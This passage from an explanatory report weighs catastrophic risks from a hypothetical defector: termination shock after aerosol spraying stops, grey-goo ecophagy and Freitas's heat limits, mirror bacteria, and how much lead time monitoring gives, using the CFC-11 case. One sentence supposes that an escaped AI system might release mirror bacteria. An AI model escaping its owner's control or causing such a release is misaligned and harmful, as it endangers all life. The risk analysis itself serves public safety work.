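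The law is patchy. Many US states have considered bills to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and use, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026). The Centre for Future Generations finds that no treaty covers the deliberate, non-hostile release of particles in the stratosphere. It is also unclear whether a country's sovereignty extends that high.

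Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, announced a research plan with 45 activities and wrote that, six decades after the first papers, nobody can say whether the world could ever use the method responsibly. The method is already attracting money and strategic interest. But a company's $75 million is far less than the tens of billions of dollars a year that a fleet would cost, so for now these projects make a future free driver more likely without making one possible today.

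### What happens if the spraying stops

Particles hide warming without removing its cause. Suppose a programme keeps the Earth 1 °C cooler for fifty years while greenhouse gases continue to build up. If the flights stop, the particles fall out within a year or two, but the greenhouse gases remain. The hidden warming then arrives quickly, an effect researchers call termination shock.

The oceans would slow the rebound somewhat, but most of the warming could come back within a decade or so. A rise of 1 °C in ten years would be more than four times as fast as today's warming. If 5 °C of warming had been hidden, as in one scenario that *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* discusses, the rebound could be five times faster than that. Farmers would have very little time to change crops, and many plants and animals would have no time to move.

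*A Fate Worse Than Warming?* treats the rapid warming that would follow if spraying stopped as the greatest danger of stratospheric aerosol injection. It rates a direct ecological catastrophe as highly unlikely, and the risk from a small, well-coordinated programme as negligible. A thick layer of particles is riskier because the world would depend on aircraft to maintain it. A nuclear war or a severe pandemic could ground those aircraft, and the survivors would then face rapid warming as well.

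A single defector could exploit this dependence by threatening to stop the flights if it ran the only fleet, or by attacking the aircraft and bases if someone else ran it. But the remaining particles would delay the shock for several months after the flights ended, and anyone who restarted the spraying in that time could prevent it. One spare fleet in any capable country would be enough, so the defector would have to disable every fleet and keep them all on the ground.

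Even then, the defector would only expose warming caused by everybody's earlier emissions. The heat would last as long as those gases did, but somebody could put the particles back in the air as soon as they had aircraft to carry them.

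## Could self-replicating machines or organisms consume the biosphere?

Machines or organisms that copy themselves in the wild could do their damage without further help from a defector, whereas ruining the air would require keeping chemical plants or aircraft running for years. In principle, a few grams released into the wild could keep multiplying until they ran out of living things to eat. When machines do this, researchers call it ecophagy and most other people call it grey goo. The machines would be about as small as microbes and would find their own food, unlike self-replicating industry, which needs mines and power plants.

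The engineer Eric Drexler described the danger in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler expected people to learn to build things molecule by molecule, using tiny machines that could also copy themselves. He warned that tough, omnivorous machines might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The idea reached a much wider audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that some research was too dangerous to continue.

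The same month, Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, published the first systematic estimate of how fast this could happen. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) concluded that such machines would give off enough heat for people to notice them in time.

### What would slow the machines down

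Freitas assumed that the machines would get both their carbon and their energy from living things. Rock is a poor source of both, with roughly a thousandth as much carbon by weight and almost no usable energy.

The smallest machine that could do the job would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing got in its way, the total mass M would grow as

M = M₀·e^(t/τ)

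where M₀ is the mass at the start, t the time since then and τ the copying time. A single machine would need about 76 copying times to turn all the carbon in the biosphere into copies of itself, which is just over two hours. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to divide, and they can't eat everything.

Distance is one of several obstacles that would slow the consumption of the biosphere. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would take about a month to reach the far side of the Earth. Freitas didn't count this as a firm limit, because releasing them in many places would shorten the journey.

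A shortage of particular elements could also slow copying. The designs that Freitas considered are 4 to 8% sulphur, compared with 0.2% for the human body. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, though other designs might need less.

Living things also grow back. Freitas estimated that natural regrowth would keep pace with the machines until they ate somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass a year. Regrowth doesn't help against fast machines, but it makes it harder for machines to succeed by working slowly enough to go unnoticed.

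Heat is the limit Freitas relied on most. Taking molecules apart and rebuilding them releases waste heat, and Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules. If the machines worked too fast, they would overheat the biomass they were consuming.

### Reworking the heat limit

The world's living things weigh very roughly 10¹⁵ kilograms when dry. Suppose machines convert all of it in 20 months, or 5.3×10⁷ seconds. Spread over the Earth's surface, the extra heat would be

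Q = (10¹⁵ kg × 10⁸ J/kg) / (5.1×10¹⁴ m² × 5.3×10⁷ s) ≈ 3.7 W/m²

That would eventually warm the Earth by nearly 3 °C, using Catling and colleagues' estimate of 0.75 °C per watt per square metre. Freitas's figure for 20 months is 4 °C, which is close partly because two differences happen to nearly cancel out. Freitas started from 5×10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, which includes a lot of water, and so got about 20 watts per square metre. Freitas also left out the greenhouse effect, so each watt caused only about a quarter as much warming as in Catling and colleagues' estimate.

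Freitas's table shows how speed trades off against heat. Its times are for the last doubling, when the machines consume the remaining half of the biosphere. By Freitas's rule, the whole period in which heat limits their growth would last about twice as long.

| Global warming in Freitas's model | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 10 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | about 20 months | 2 months |
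| 19 °C | 4 months | 12 days |
| 92 °C (water boils) | 12 days | about 1 day |

Treating these as minimum times has two problems. The oceans would absorb most of the heat at first, so 20 months of heating would raise the global temperature by only about half a degree. The global average can also vary by a tenth or two of a degree from one year to the next, so the warming would be noticed late.

The other problem is that living matter doesn't contain enough energy. Dry wood holds about 19 megajoules per kilogram, so a machine that needed 100 megajoules to build a kilogram of copies would have to burn more than 5 kilograms of wood. Freitas noticed that the machines might run out of chemical energy before they finished, but didn't include this limit in the heat calculation. The machines could also use sunlight, but most of that light would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra heat therefore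 can't be much more than 19 megajoules for each kilogram eaten, which averages about 0.7 watts per square metre over 20 months. Machines that stayed below 3.7 watts per square metre could consume the biosphere in under four months.

Heat is a better warning sign locally. Suppose a forest has 10 kilograms of dry plant matter on each square metre. If machines consumed it in a day, they would release about 2,200 watts of heat per square metre, roughly twice what the midday sun delivers, and wildfire-monitoring satellites would almost certainly detect it. If they took 20 months, they would release less than 4 watts per square metre, which would be hard to detect from orbit, although people would notice the forest dying. The machines therefore can't consume a forest quickly without releasing a lot of heat, but it remains unclear how much warning people would have of a fast attack.

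### Objections from Finney and McCluskey

Freitas's paper drew two detailed replies within a few weeks, both on internet mailing lists. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) welcomed the numbers but thought the conclusion much too reassuring. He argued that the 20-month scenario only makes sense if the machines are meant to consume the whole biosphere undetected. People would investigate as soon as they lost a city such as New York, without waiting for the global temperature to rise.

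Freitas also considers machines that make no attempt to hide. They run hotter, so they are easier to detect, but they also finish sooner, and detecting an attack helps little if nobody can stop it.

Finney also thought 100 megajoules per kilogram was too high. By Freitas's own figures, plants need only about 38 megajoules to capture a kilogram of carbon. At 10 megajoules, a scenario Freitas expected to last seven months would take about three weeks. Freitas argued that a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would need very complicated chemistry, and that early designs were unlikely to be much more efficient than enzymes that evolved over billions of years. That argument is reasonable for early machines, but it is less reassuring about an actor whose AI can keep improving the design.

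In *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, Peter McCluskey (2000) pointed out that killing a living thing may take far less energy than turning it into machines. If so, the heat limit should be based on the energy needed to kill, and the destruction could spread perhaps ten times faster. Freitas did discuss attacks meant to destroy life rather than convert it, and thought the best time to stop them was while the machines were still multiplying. That seems right, but it means heat from the final stage would come too late to be a useful warning.

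Both critics complained that Freitas treated detection as the hard part. McCluskey cited AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as threats that people noticed early but failed to contain. Finney objected that Freitas gave the defenders robots that could inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year, but gave the attackers machines less efficient than a leaf. Freitas answered that defenders can prepare in advance and that breaking a machine is easier than building one. This may be true, but it depends on someone having built the defensive machines first.

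One of Freitas's own scenarios also fits badly with the conclusion. In it, machines that float in the air and use sunlight and carbon dioxide go from blocking 1% of the sunlight to blocking most of it in about three and a half hours. Freitas thought that sensitive dust monitors could find them much earlier, but this would work only if the monitors were already in place and people knew what to look for.

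The heat limit makes it very unlikely that machines could consume the biosphere in two hours, but it is weak evidence that the rest of the world would have 20 months to respond.

### Could anyone build such machines?

Nobody has built a machine of this kind, or anything close to it. It would have to find food, digest thousands of substances, survive rain and sunlight, and carry all the tools needed to copy itself, all within a space smaller than most bacteria. Freitas thought that building one would take a long, deliberate effort and that one was very unlikely to arise by accident. He still recommended an immediate international moratorium on experiments with foraging machines that copy themselves.

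Drexler later played down the risk of an accident too, because a manufacturer has no use for machines that can survive in the wild. A small factory that needs purified chemicals and outside power would be simpler to design and more productive, and it would stop working if somebody took it outside. This is a good reason not to expect a careless defector to release grey goo, but a malicious one would want machines that survive outdoors. Such a defector would need a technology that Davidson and Hadshar place in the last stage of their industrial explosion. Their main evidence for this technology is an analogy with fruit flies and rats.

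Microscopic things that copy themselves already exist. If a bacterium divided every 20 minutes and never ran short of food, its descendants would outweigh the rest of the biosphere in about a day and a half. This hasn't happened in billions of years because bacteria run out of nutrients, other microbes poison them or compete with them, viruses and predators kill them, and immune systems clear them out of larger bodies. A bacterium that escaped most of these controls would be a more realistic danger than grey goo.

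### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Someone would have to make it, because existing life evolves in small steps and can't reverse all these molecules at once.

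Some scientists used to want to create mirror life. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to choose exciting ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria were a favourite, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The foundation awarded two related grants that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. The geneticist George Church had earlier proposed, in a book with Ed Regis, that mirror life would be safe because it wouldn't interact with other life. But an organism that nothing else can break down is dangerous if it can keep reproducing, as *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* explains.

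Church was one of the 38 scientists who warned against mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* that December. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates. The 38 scientists reported that most of them had at first been sceptical of the risk. They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would invade many ecosystems and fatally infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence emerges that it would be safe.

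Their main concern is the immune system, which recognises microbes largely by shape. *Microbial Primer* explains that receptors on human cells normally detect bacteria by binding to certain molecules on them, but nearly all of those molecules are handed, so the mirror versions probably wouldn't fit. The white blood cells that chase, swallow and digest bacteria rely on similar binding. Antibodies are more flexible, and the body might be able to make some that bind to mirror molecules, but to produce a strong antibody response it usually has to cut up the invader's proteins and display the pieces. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably lead to antibodies.

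Bacteria regularly enter the body through small injuries and the lining of the gut and lungs. A healthy immune system kills them before they multiply. If the immune system failed to kill a mirror bacterium, the bacterium might not need the specialized traits that ordinary germs use to infect a particular host, so Adamala and colleagues expect it to threaten a wide range of species. They think the immune systems of plants and invertebrates would also have trouble stopping it, although biologists know less about those systems.

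In the wild, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Many microscopic animals that eat ordinary bacteria might be unable to digest mirror ones, and most natural antibiotics might not work on them.

Mirror bacteria could keep infecting people, crops and livestock for as long as they remained in the soil, water and dust, whereas a pandemic of an ordinary disease leaves the land habitable for survivors. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes a lecture in which the immunologist David Relman spoke of an ongoing risk of fatal infection and widespread extinctions. If that happened, people might need sealed shelters even where the temperature and air were normal.

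### How strong are the doubts?

No one has tested any of this on a mirror bacterium, because none exists. The evidence comes from single molecules, and a whole cell might behave differently.

The immune system may be better able to fight mirror bacteria than the warning suggests. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) notes that some of the body's chemical defences are less sensitive to handedness, and that it's uncertain whether white blood cells could swallow and kill mirror bacteria. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* gives more direct evidence from ordinary bacteria whose coats are made of mirror-handed amino acids. A vaccine based on one such coat produced antibodies that helped white blood cells swallow the bacteria, though the vaccine was specially designed to provoke a response. The article concludes that mammals would not be completely defenceless, but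 that depending on this kind of immunity to survive would not be ideal.

Ting Zhu (2025), who leads a mirror-molecule laboratory at Westlake University in China, reports another argument from critics of the warning. Bacteria carry complex sugars whose handedness is more mixed than that of proteins or DNA, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune reaction than mirror proteins do alone.

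These are good reasons to doubt that every infection would be fatal, but they have much less bearing on whether the bacteria could establish themselves outdoors. The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington has also questioned this in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, because mirror bacteria would be at a competitive disadvantage. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues accept that this is a handicap but point out that some nutrients have no handedness, and that many environments contain enough of them for common bacteria to grow.

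Bacteria that grow slowly can still become numerous if nothing kills them. Suppose the ordinary bacteria in a patch of soil double every day but half of them die, so the population stays level. A mirror bacterium that doubled only once a month but hardly ever died would multiply about 4,000-fold in a year. In reality, some of the mirror bacteria would starve, and competitors would take much of their food. Nobody knows whether this would outweigh the advantage of rarely being killed, and the answer probably differs from place to place. Adamala and colleagues argue that even a bacterium confined to a few ecosystems could do unprecedented and irreversible harm.

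Other critics mainly dispute the timing. Zhu, whose laboratory took nearly four years to make one fragment of a mirror protein, considers a mirror organism well beyond present-day science. A living cell needs hundreds or thousands of different components, and biologists can't yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* quotes the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall, who calls the concerns "very theoretical", and two founders or employees of companies that develop mirror-molecule drugs, who warn against panic or early restrictions. Those companies have a commercial interest in keeping the field open. But several scientists who signed the warning had hoped to create mirror bacteria, so their change of mind went against their own research interests.

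The two sides largely agree on the basic facts. Adamala and colleagues also wrote that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would require major advances. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) suggests 10 to 30 years. Such forecasts are hard to make even when research proceeds at its usual pace, and mirror life may arrive sooner than they predict if AI does much of the laboratory planning.

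### Moratorium proposals and official reviews

The warning led to a long series of meetings on mirror life, held during 2025 in Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that some speakers at symposia in Japan still argued for creating it, mostly because it could speed up the search for drugs and new materials. Adamala and colleagues had already pointed out that chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, so creating the bacteria would add little benefit.

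They want governments to forbid research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and funders to refuse to pay for it. They also want to stop anyone from producing certain key components. Research on mirror-molecule drugs and most research on synthetic cells would continue without new restrictions.

Zhu thinks it is too early for a moratorium on basic research and compares imposing one now to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. Zhu would rather wait until somebody assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to pass laws, and they would know more by then. Waiting is sensible if progress after that checkpoint is slow. But if several laboratories had AI that could do years of work in months, the first mirror cell might follow very soon after.

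Zhu also supports a voluntary commitment not to create anything, of either handedness, that could endanger health or the environment. So the disagreement is more about how early to restrict the steps towards mirror bacteria than about whether to release them. The synthetic biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

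Official bodies have studied the question but mostly haven't settled it. The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and published the proceedings in 2026. The proceedings record participants' views on risks, benefits and the governance of milestones, not recommendations from the academies. The Congressional Research Service wrote a brief on how existing oversight might apply.

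RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) argues that containment would be impossible once a viable mirror organism existed, because the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly. The usual approach of letting a technology develop and then managing its harms would therefore fail, and prevention would be the only reliable defence. "Impossible" may be too strong if the first organism is weak and its makers destroy it at once, but other laboratories would probably still know that one could be made.

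### Is one release enough?

A single release of grey goo could consume the biosphere only if the machines could eat nearly everything, work in every climate and withstand whatever people used against them. Less capable machines would do limited damage. For example, Freitas worried about simple machines that could eat only tyre rubber and asphalt. They could ruin the world's roads, but the asphalt in those roads weighs less than 1% of Freitas's figure for the mass of all living things.

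Mirror bacteria wouldn't have to be nearly as capable as something that eats the biosphere. They would only need to survive somewhere outdoors and infect other organisms from there. They could also evolve, so a strain that started out badly adapted might improve as it spread. A well-designed machine would probably copy itself too exactly to evolve this way.

A single escaped cell would still probably die. Most species that people carry to a new place fail to establish themselves, and a mirror bacterium might fail many times before it succeeded. But only one escape would need to succeed, and earlier failures don't make the next escape less dangerous. If each escape had a 1% chance of leading to a lasting population, 100 independent escapes would produce at least one such population about 63% of the time.

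The bacteria would also be harder to notice at first. They would live on the same scarce nutrients as other microbes and give off no unusual heat, so satellites couldn't find them. The first sign might be sick animals or plants in which ordinary tests found nothing.

A careless defector has little reason to make self-replicating machines or mirror bacteria, since both offer small profits compared with safer methods. A malicious human would risk their own life along with everyone else's. Mirror bacteria can't infect computers, so an AI system that has escaped its owner's control would have the least to lose.

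## Would the others notice in time?

The useful measure is lead time, the time between when people can detect a threat and when its damage becomes irreversible. Mirror bacteria could spread for months before anyone knew they existed, while anyone with satellite images could see a defector's power plants being built. Even a threat that people notice early is hard to stop if it grows faster than they can respond.

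### Calculating lead time

Suppose a threat doubles in size every T years, and people can first detect it at a fraction f of the size at which its damage becomes irreversible. It still has to grow by a factor of 1/f. In L years it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T), and setting the two equal gives the lead time:

L = T × log₂(1/f)

If the threat becomes visible at a thousandth of its catastrophic size, it has about ten doublings left, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

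| Doubling time | Lead time if visible at 1/10 | At 1/1,000 | At 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 years (automated industry) | 4 years | 12 years | 24 years |
| 1 month | 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1 week | 3 weeks | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 1 day | 3 days | 10 days | 20 days |

Instruments ten times as sensitive would detect something that is growing only 3.3 doublings earlier. That adds four years of warning about automated industry, but only three days about something that doubles daily.

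People must detect the threat, decide what to do and act within the lead time. If that takes six years altogether, they must detect an industry that doubles every 1.2 years by the time it reaches 1/32 of its catastrophic size, or about 1/4,000 if it doubles every six months. No instrument could detect an organism that doubles every week early enough, because six years is more than 300 doublings, and the descendants of a single bacterium would outweigh the rest of the biosphere after little more than 100.

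### The CFC-11 case

The best real test of catching someone who breaks an atmospheric treaty is the case of CFC-11, which took roughly six years to deal with. Manufacturers used this gas in refrigeration and to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light, and it stays in the air for about 50 years, according to the Associated Press (2018). The 1987 Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop making it by 2010, and they had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam still leaked some, but the amount in the air fell by about 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012.

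Then the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) calculated in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000. The extra 13,000 tonnes a year was only about 0.2% of the CFC-11 already in the air.

Members of the group had raised the slowdown at conferences in 2016. At first they couldn't tell whether somebody was releasing more gas or air currents were carrying less of it up to the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it. Several measurements pointed to new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, as it would if a northern source had increased. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with those of industrial gases from eastern Asia. Atmospheric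 models couldn't reproduce these changes without higher emissions, though they suggested air currents might explain up to half of the apparent increase. Old foam was an unlikely source, because the share of its gas that leaked each year would have had to double in 15 years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

Finding the source took another year. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two stations close enough to China to pick up its pollution. They then used weather models to trace where the polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced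 mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. That was at least 40 to 60% of the global increase, according to *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA); nobody has located the source of the rest.

Air samples couldn't show which industry was responsible either, but campaigners at the Environmental Investigation Agency and reporters at the New York Times had already suggested that Chinese foam makers were using the gas, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, as HVACR News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports. The authorities also closed some illegal plants.

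It worked. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) found in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that emissions had fallen by 18,000 tonnes in a year, to about 52,000. According to CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, Montzka called the episode "a major test of the Montreal Protocol" and said the treaty appeared to have passed.

| Date | Event | Years since emissions began to rise |
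|---|---|---|
| Early 2013 | Emissions begin to rise | 0 |
| May 2018 | Scientists publish the evidence | 5 |
| May 2019 | Scientists trace about half of the rise to eastern China | 6 |
| During 2019 | Emissions return to their earlier level | 6 to 7 |
| February 2021 | Scientists report the fall | 8 |

The illegal emissions took far longer to detect than to stop, even though the instruments were very sensitive. The delay did limited harm because the illegal production never grew very large. If the extra emissions had doubled every 1.2 years, they would have exceeded 400,000 tonnes a year after six years, more than global emissions at their peak in the late 1980s. The producers also wanted to save money and worked in a country whose government was prepared to act. The case is therefore good evidence that scientists can detect a leak of a known gas, but weaker evidence that they could detect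 a fast-growing or determined defector in time.

### Gases at ground stations

The formula gives a fairly reassuring result for a defector who openly releases a long-lived greenhouse gas. Good instruments can measure many such gases at around one part per trillion. For a typical synthetic gas, that is about 27,000 tonnes in the whole atmosphere, or 1/11,000 of the 300 million tonnes in the RAND scenario. If the total doubles every 1.2 years, the lead time is about 16 years. Even a response as slow as the whole CFC-11 episode would finish nine years before the defector reached 300 million tonnes, with less than 1% of that amount released.

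This assumes that somebody is measuring the gas being released. The Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), which runs one of the two main networks, provides station data on more than 50 gases (Western, 2025, *New data sets from the global AGAGE network*). A defector could choose a gas outside that set. If nobody recognised it until the defector had released 1% of the total, the lead time would fall to eight years, hardly longer than it took to deal with CFC-11.

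Detecting a gas also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its source. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make a common refrigerant. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) reports that measurements put global emissions in 2023 at about 14,200 tonnes, while governments' reports and known sources imply only 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes a year. It says that known sources can't account for 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes of the 2023 emissions, and that the gap has lasted for years. The gap is about as large as the illegal increase in CFC-11, so the quick success of 2019 may not be typical.

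The main obstacle is a shortage of stations near the sources. Remote stations can measure the global total, but to locate a source, scientists need a station within about 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres of it, according to *Atmospheric Monitoring of Substances Controlled under the Montreal Protocol* (Mylona, 2025). The CFC-11 investigators were lucky that two stations lay downwind of Shandong. In 2020, a group of ozone researchers reported that all of South America, most of Africa and much of Asia largely lacked coverage, according to NRDC's *World Ozone and Climate Treaty Needs More Eyes on the Sky*.

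Experts advising the treaty's members have proposed ten locations that would fill the biggest gaps, and a pilot project is under way on Bhola Island in Bangladesh. Mylona puts the cost of a station with continuous measurements at $1.1 to 2.4 million over its first five years, so ten would cost at most about $24 million, which is very little compared with what is at stake. But the plan calls for about two years of bottled air samples at each site before anyone installs the permanent instruments. Governments therefore need to start work on the stations before a suspicious gas appears if they want to use them to trace it.

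### Heat and land use from orbit

Satellites could give a long warning of runaway industry. A defector on course to warm the Earth by 3 °C with waste heat would eventually use about 2×10¹⁵ watts. Twelve years earlier, when it used a thousandth of that, it would already be using a tenth as much energy as the whole world does today. If it ran on solar power, its panels would by then cover about 50,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Costa Rica.

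AI has made such changes easier to find. In July 2025, Google DeepMind released AlphaEarth Foundations, a model that combines satellite photographs, radar and other data into yearly maps of the world's land in 10-metre squares. The first satellite of FireSat, a planned fleet that uses heat sensors and AI to detect small wildfires, reached orbit in March 2025. Similar sensors could help locate hot industrial sites that a defector had tried to disguise.

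Measuring temperatures would be a poor substitute for watching the factories. At a thousandth of the dangerous level, the waste heat would add only 0.004 watts per square metre, averaged over the globe. That is less than 1/300 of the energy imbalance that greenhouse gases and other changes already cause. The warming would be obvious only when the waste heat was a few doublings away from the dangerous level.

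Recognising what the pictures mean is harder, because a careless defector's factories would look like anyone else's and other economies might be growing nearly as fast. Twelve years before the danger point, the defector would have done almost no harm to the global climate, so its neighbours would have to act on a forecast. If they argued about it for six years, its industry would grow 32-fold. If the industry doubled every six months, those twelve years would shrink to five, making delay even more dangerous.

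Waste heat allows some extra time, because the oceans delay the warming. The damage therefore becomes irreversible some years after the industry is large enough to cause it.

### Organisms that nobody is looking for

Satellites could detect fast self-replicating machines by their heat, but not slow ones or mirror bacteria. Someone would have to look for those in soil, water or sick animals.

Suppose mirror bacteria are present in a fraction f of the places where they could live, and surveyors test n of those places at random with a perfect test. The chance of finding the bacteria at least once is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding bacteria that have reached one place in a thousand, the surveyors need about 3,000 samples. That is feasible, but they would have to keep repeating the survey, because bacteria whose range doubled every month would go from one place in a thousand to nearly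 everywhere in ten months. A yearly survey could miss the entire spread. Real bacteria would also spread in patches, and random sampling would easily miss a single infested valley.

The usual tests wouldn't work either. Genetic tests and sequencing machines rely on enzymes that fit ordinary right-handed DNA and would not read its mirror image. This also limits how much AI could help. In January 2025, researchers released METAGENE-1, a model trained on about 1.5 trillion letters of DNA and RNA from human wastewater and intended to help detect new diseases early. Such a model could help flag an unusual microbe with ordinary DNA, but only after a sequencing machine had read its genes. Detecting mirror bacteria would require different tests, such as one for mirror-handed amino acids in quantities that ordinary life doesn't produce.

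Even a good survey might come too late, because an organism can become impossible to remove long before it does most of its damage. If nobody could eradicate mirror bacteria once they had reached one place in a thousand, finding them at that point would be too late. To find them ten doublings earlier, surveyors would have to detect them at one place in a million, which would take about three million samples per survey. Early warning is realistic only in and around the laboratories that could make the bacteria.

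### Hidden stockpiles

The threat considered so far grows where people could detect it. A defector could instead make a gas in secret, store it and release it all at once. The first air sample to detect the gas would then show the full amount. In the formula, f would be 1 and the lead time would be zero.

The stockpile itself might give the defector away. Three hundred million tonnes of liquefied gas would fill about 2,000 of the largest oil tanks, which would be hard to hide from satellites unless the tanks were underground. Factories also leak. The CFC-11 studies used industry estimates that 4 to 10% of the gas escapes during production. If a fraction ℓ of the gas escapes, air sampling loses log₂(1/ℓ) doublings of warning compared with open release:

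L = T × [log₂(1/f) − log₂(1/ℓ)]

With a 4% leak, the 16 years from the earlier example shrink to about 10 or 11. If the defector's AI designed plants that leaked only 0.1%, about four years would remain, which is less time than scientists took to publish their evidence on CFC-11.

CFC-11 also shows that a stock can build up without anyone measuring it. Montzka and colleagues estimated that illegal producers made 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. Much of this went into insulating foam, which held an extra 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes by early 2020. The range is wide because air samples measure the gas that has escaped and give little information about what is still in storage. The gas in the foam will leak out over decades, but a malicious defector could store gas in tanks and release it suddenly.

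An organism needs a much smaller stockpile because it keeps growing after release. A defector could grow it in sealed tanks and then release it in thousands of places at once. If the released population was already a tenth of the size at which the damage becomes irreversible, and it doubled every week, it would reach that size in just over three weeks. Waste heat is the only threat that can't be stockpiled. A defector could build idle factories and switch them on together, but the factories would be visible before they ran.

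### Cuts to the monitoring networks

AI has improved the analysis of data, but the networks that collect it have come under pressure, especially in the United States. NOAA runs the other main network for measuring trace gases. It supplies 40% of the observations behind the global average for carbon dioxide and produces the reference standard laboratories use to calibrate their instruments, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Scientists Anticipate Less Reliance on the US in Future Carbon Monitoring*. Calibration is important because the evidence for illegal CFC-11 began with a change of less than half a per cent a year, which laboratories could easily have missed if their standards had differed slightly.

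The NOAA Global Monitoring Laboratory's *GML Response to Panel Review Recommendations* (2026) reports that the laboratory faced dismissals, early retirements and budget cuts in 2025, and that its hiring plan has been on hold since that January. Outside reviewers had told the laboratory to maintain its baseline observatories because they have no backup. Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing* reports that a pause in grant funding in April 2026 sent some staff home until the money arrived. The government's budget request for 2027 would end funding for the whole network, including Mauna Loa.

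Congress kept NOAA's research office open for 2026 after the government first asked to abolish it, and a House committee has approved a 2027 budget for the office that is only 2% lower, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). Even so, NOAA has lost about a tenth of its staff since 2024.

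Something similar happened this year to ocean monitoring, which tracks where most of the Earth's extra heat goes. In early June, the government was dismantling a $386 million network of ocean sensors (Hammerschlag, 2026, *Scientists lose critical climate monitoring in oceans along nation’s coastlines*), but Congress had rescued it by the end of the month (Mulkey, 2026, *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not*).

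In *The Imminent Data Desert*, Salawitch, McBride and colleagues (2025) warn about the future of stratospheric monitoring as NASA's Aura satellite, which has measured the ozone layer for two decades, nears the end of its life. In 2025, NASA staff were also planning to shut down working satellites that measure carbon dioxide, according to the Eos article *NASA Planning for Unauthorized Shutdown of Carbon Monitoring Satellites*.

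Other countries could take over much of this work. Europe has 38 carbon-monitoring stations, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) is discussing with China, Australia, New Zealand and the European Union how to depend less on NOAA. But a WMO official told Inside Climate News that nobody can quickly replace a laboratory with 30 years of experience maintaining the standard. A defector that began during the changeover could gain a year or two before anyone trusted the measurements enough to accuse it.

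## Could the others stop it or repair the damage?

Even an early, trusted warning is useless unless somebody can act on it. The others can try to stop the defector, block the harm as it spreads, or repair what damage they can and survive the rest.

### Stopping the defector by force

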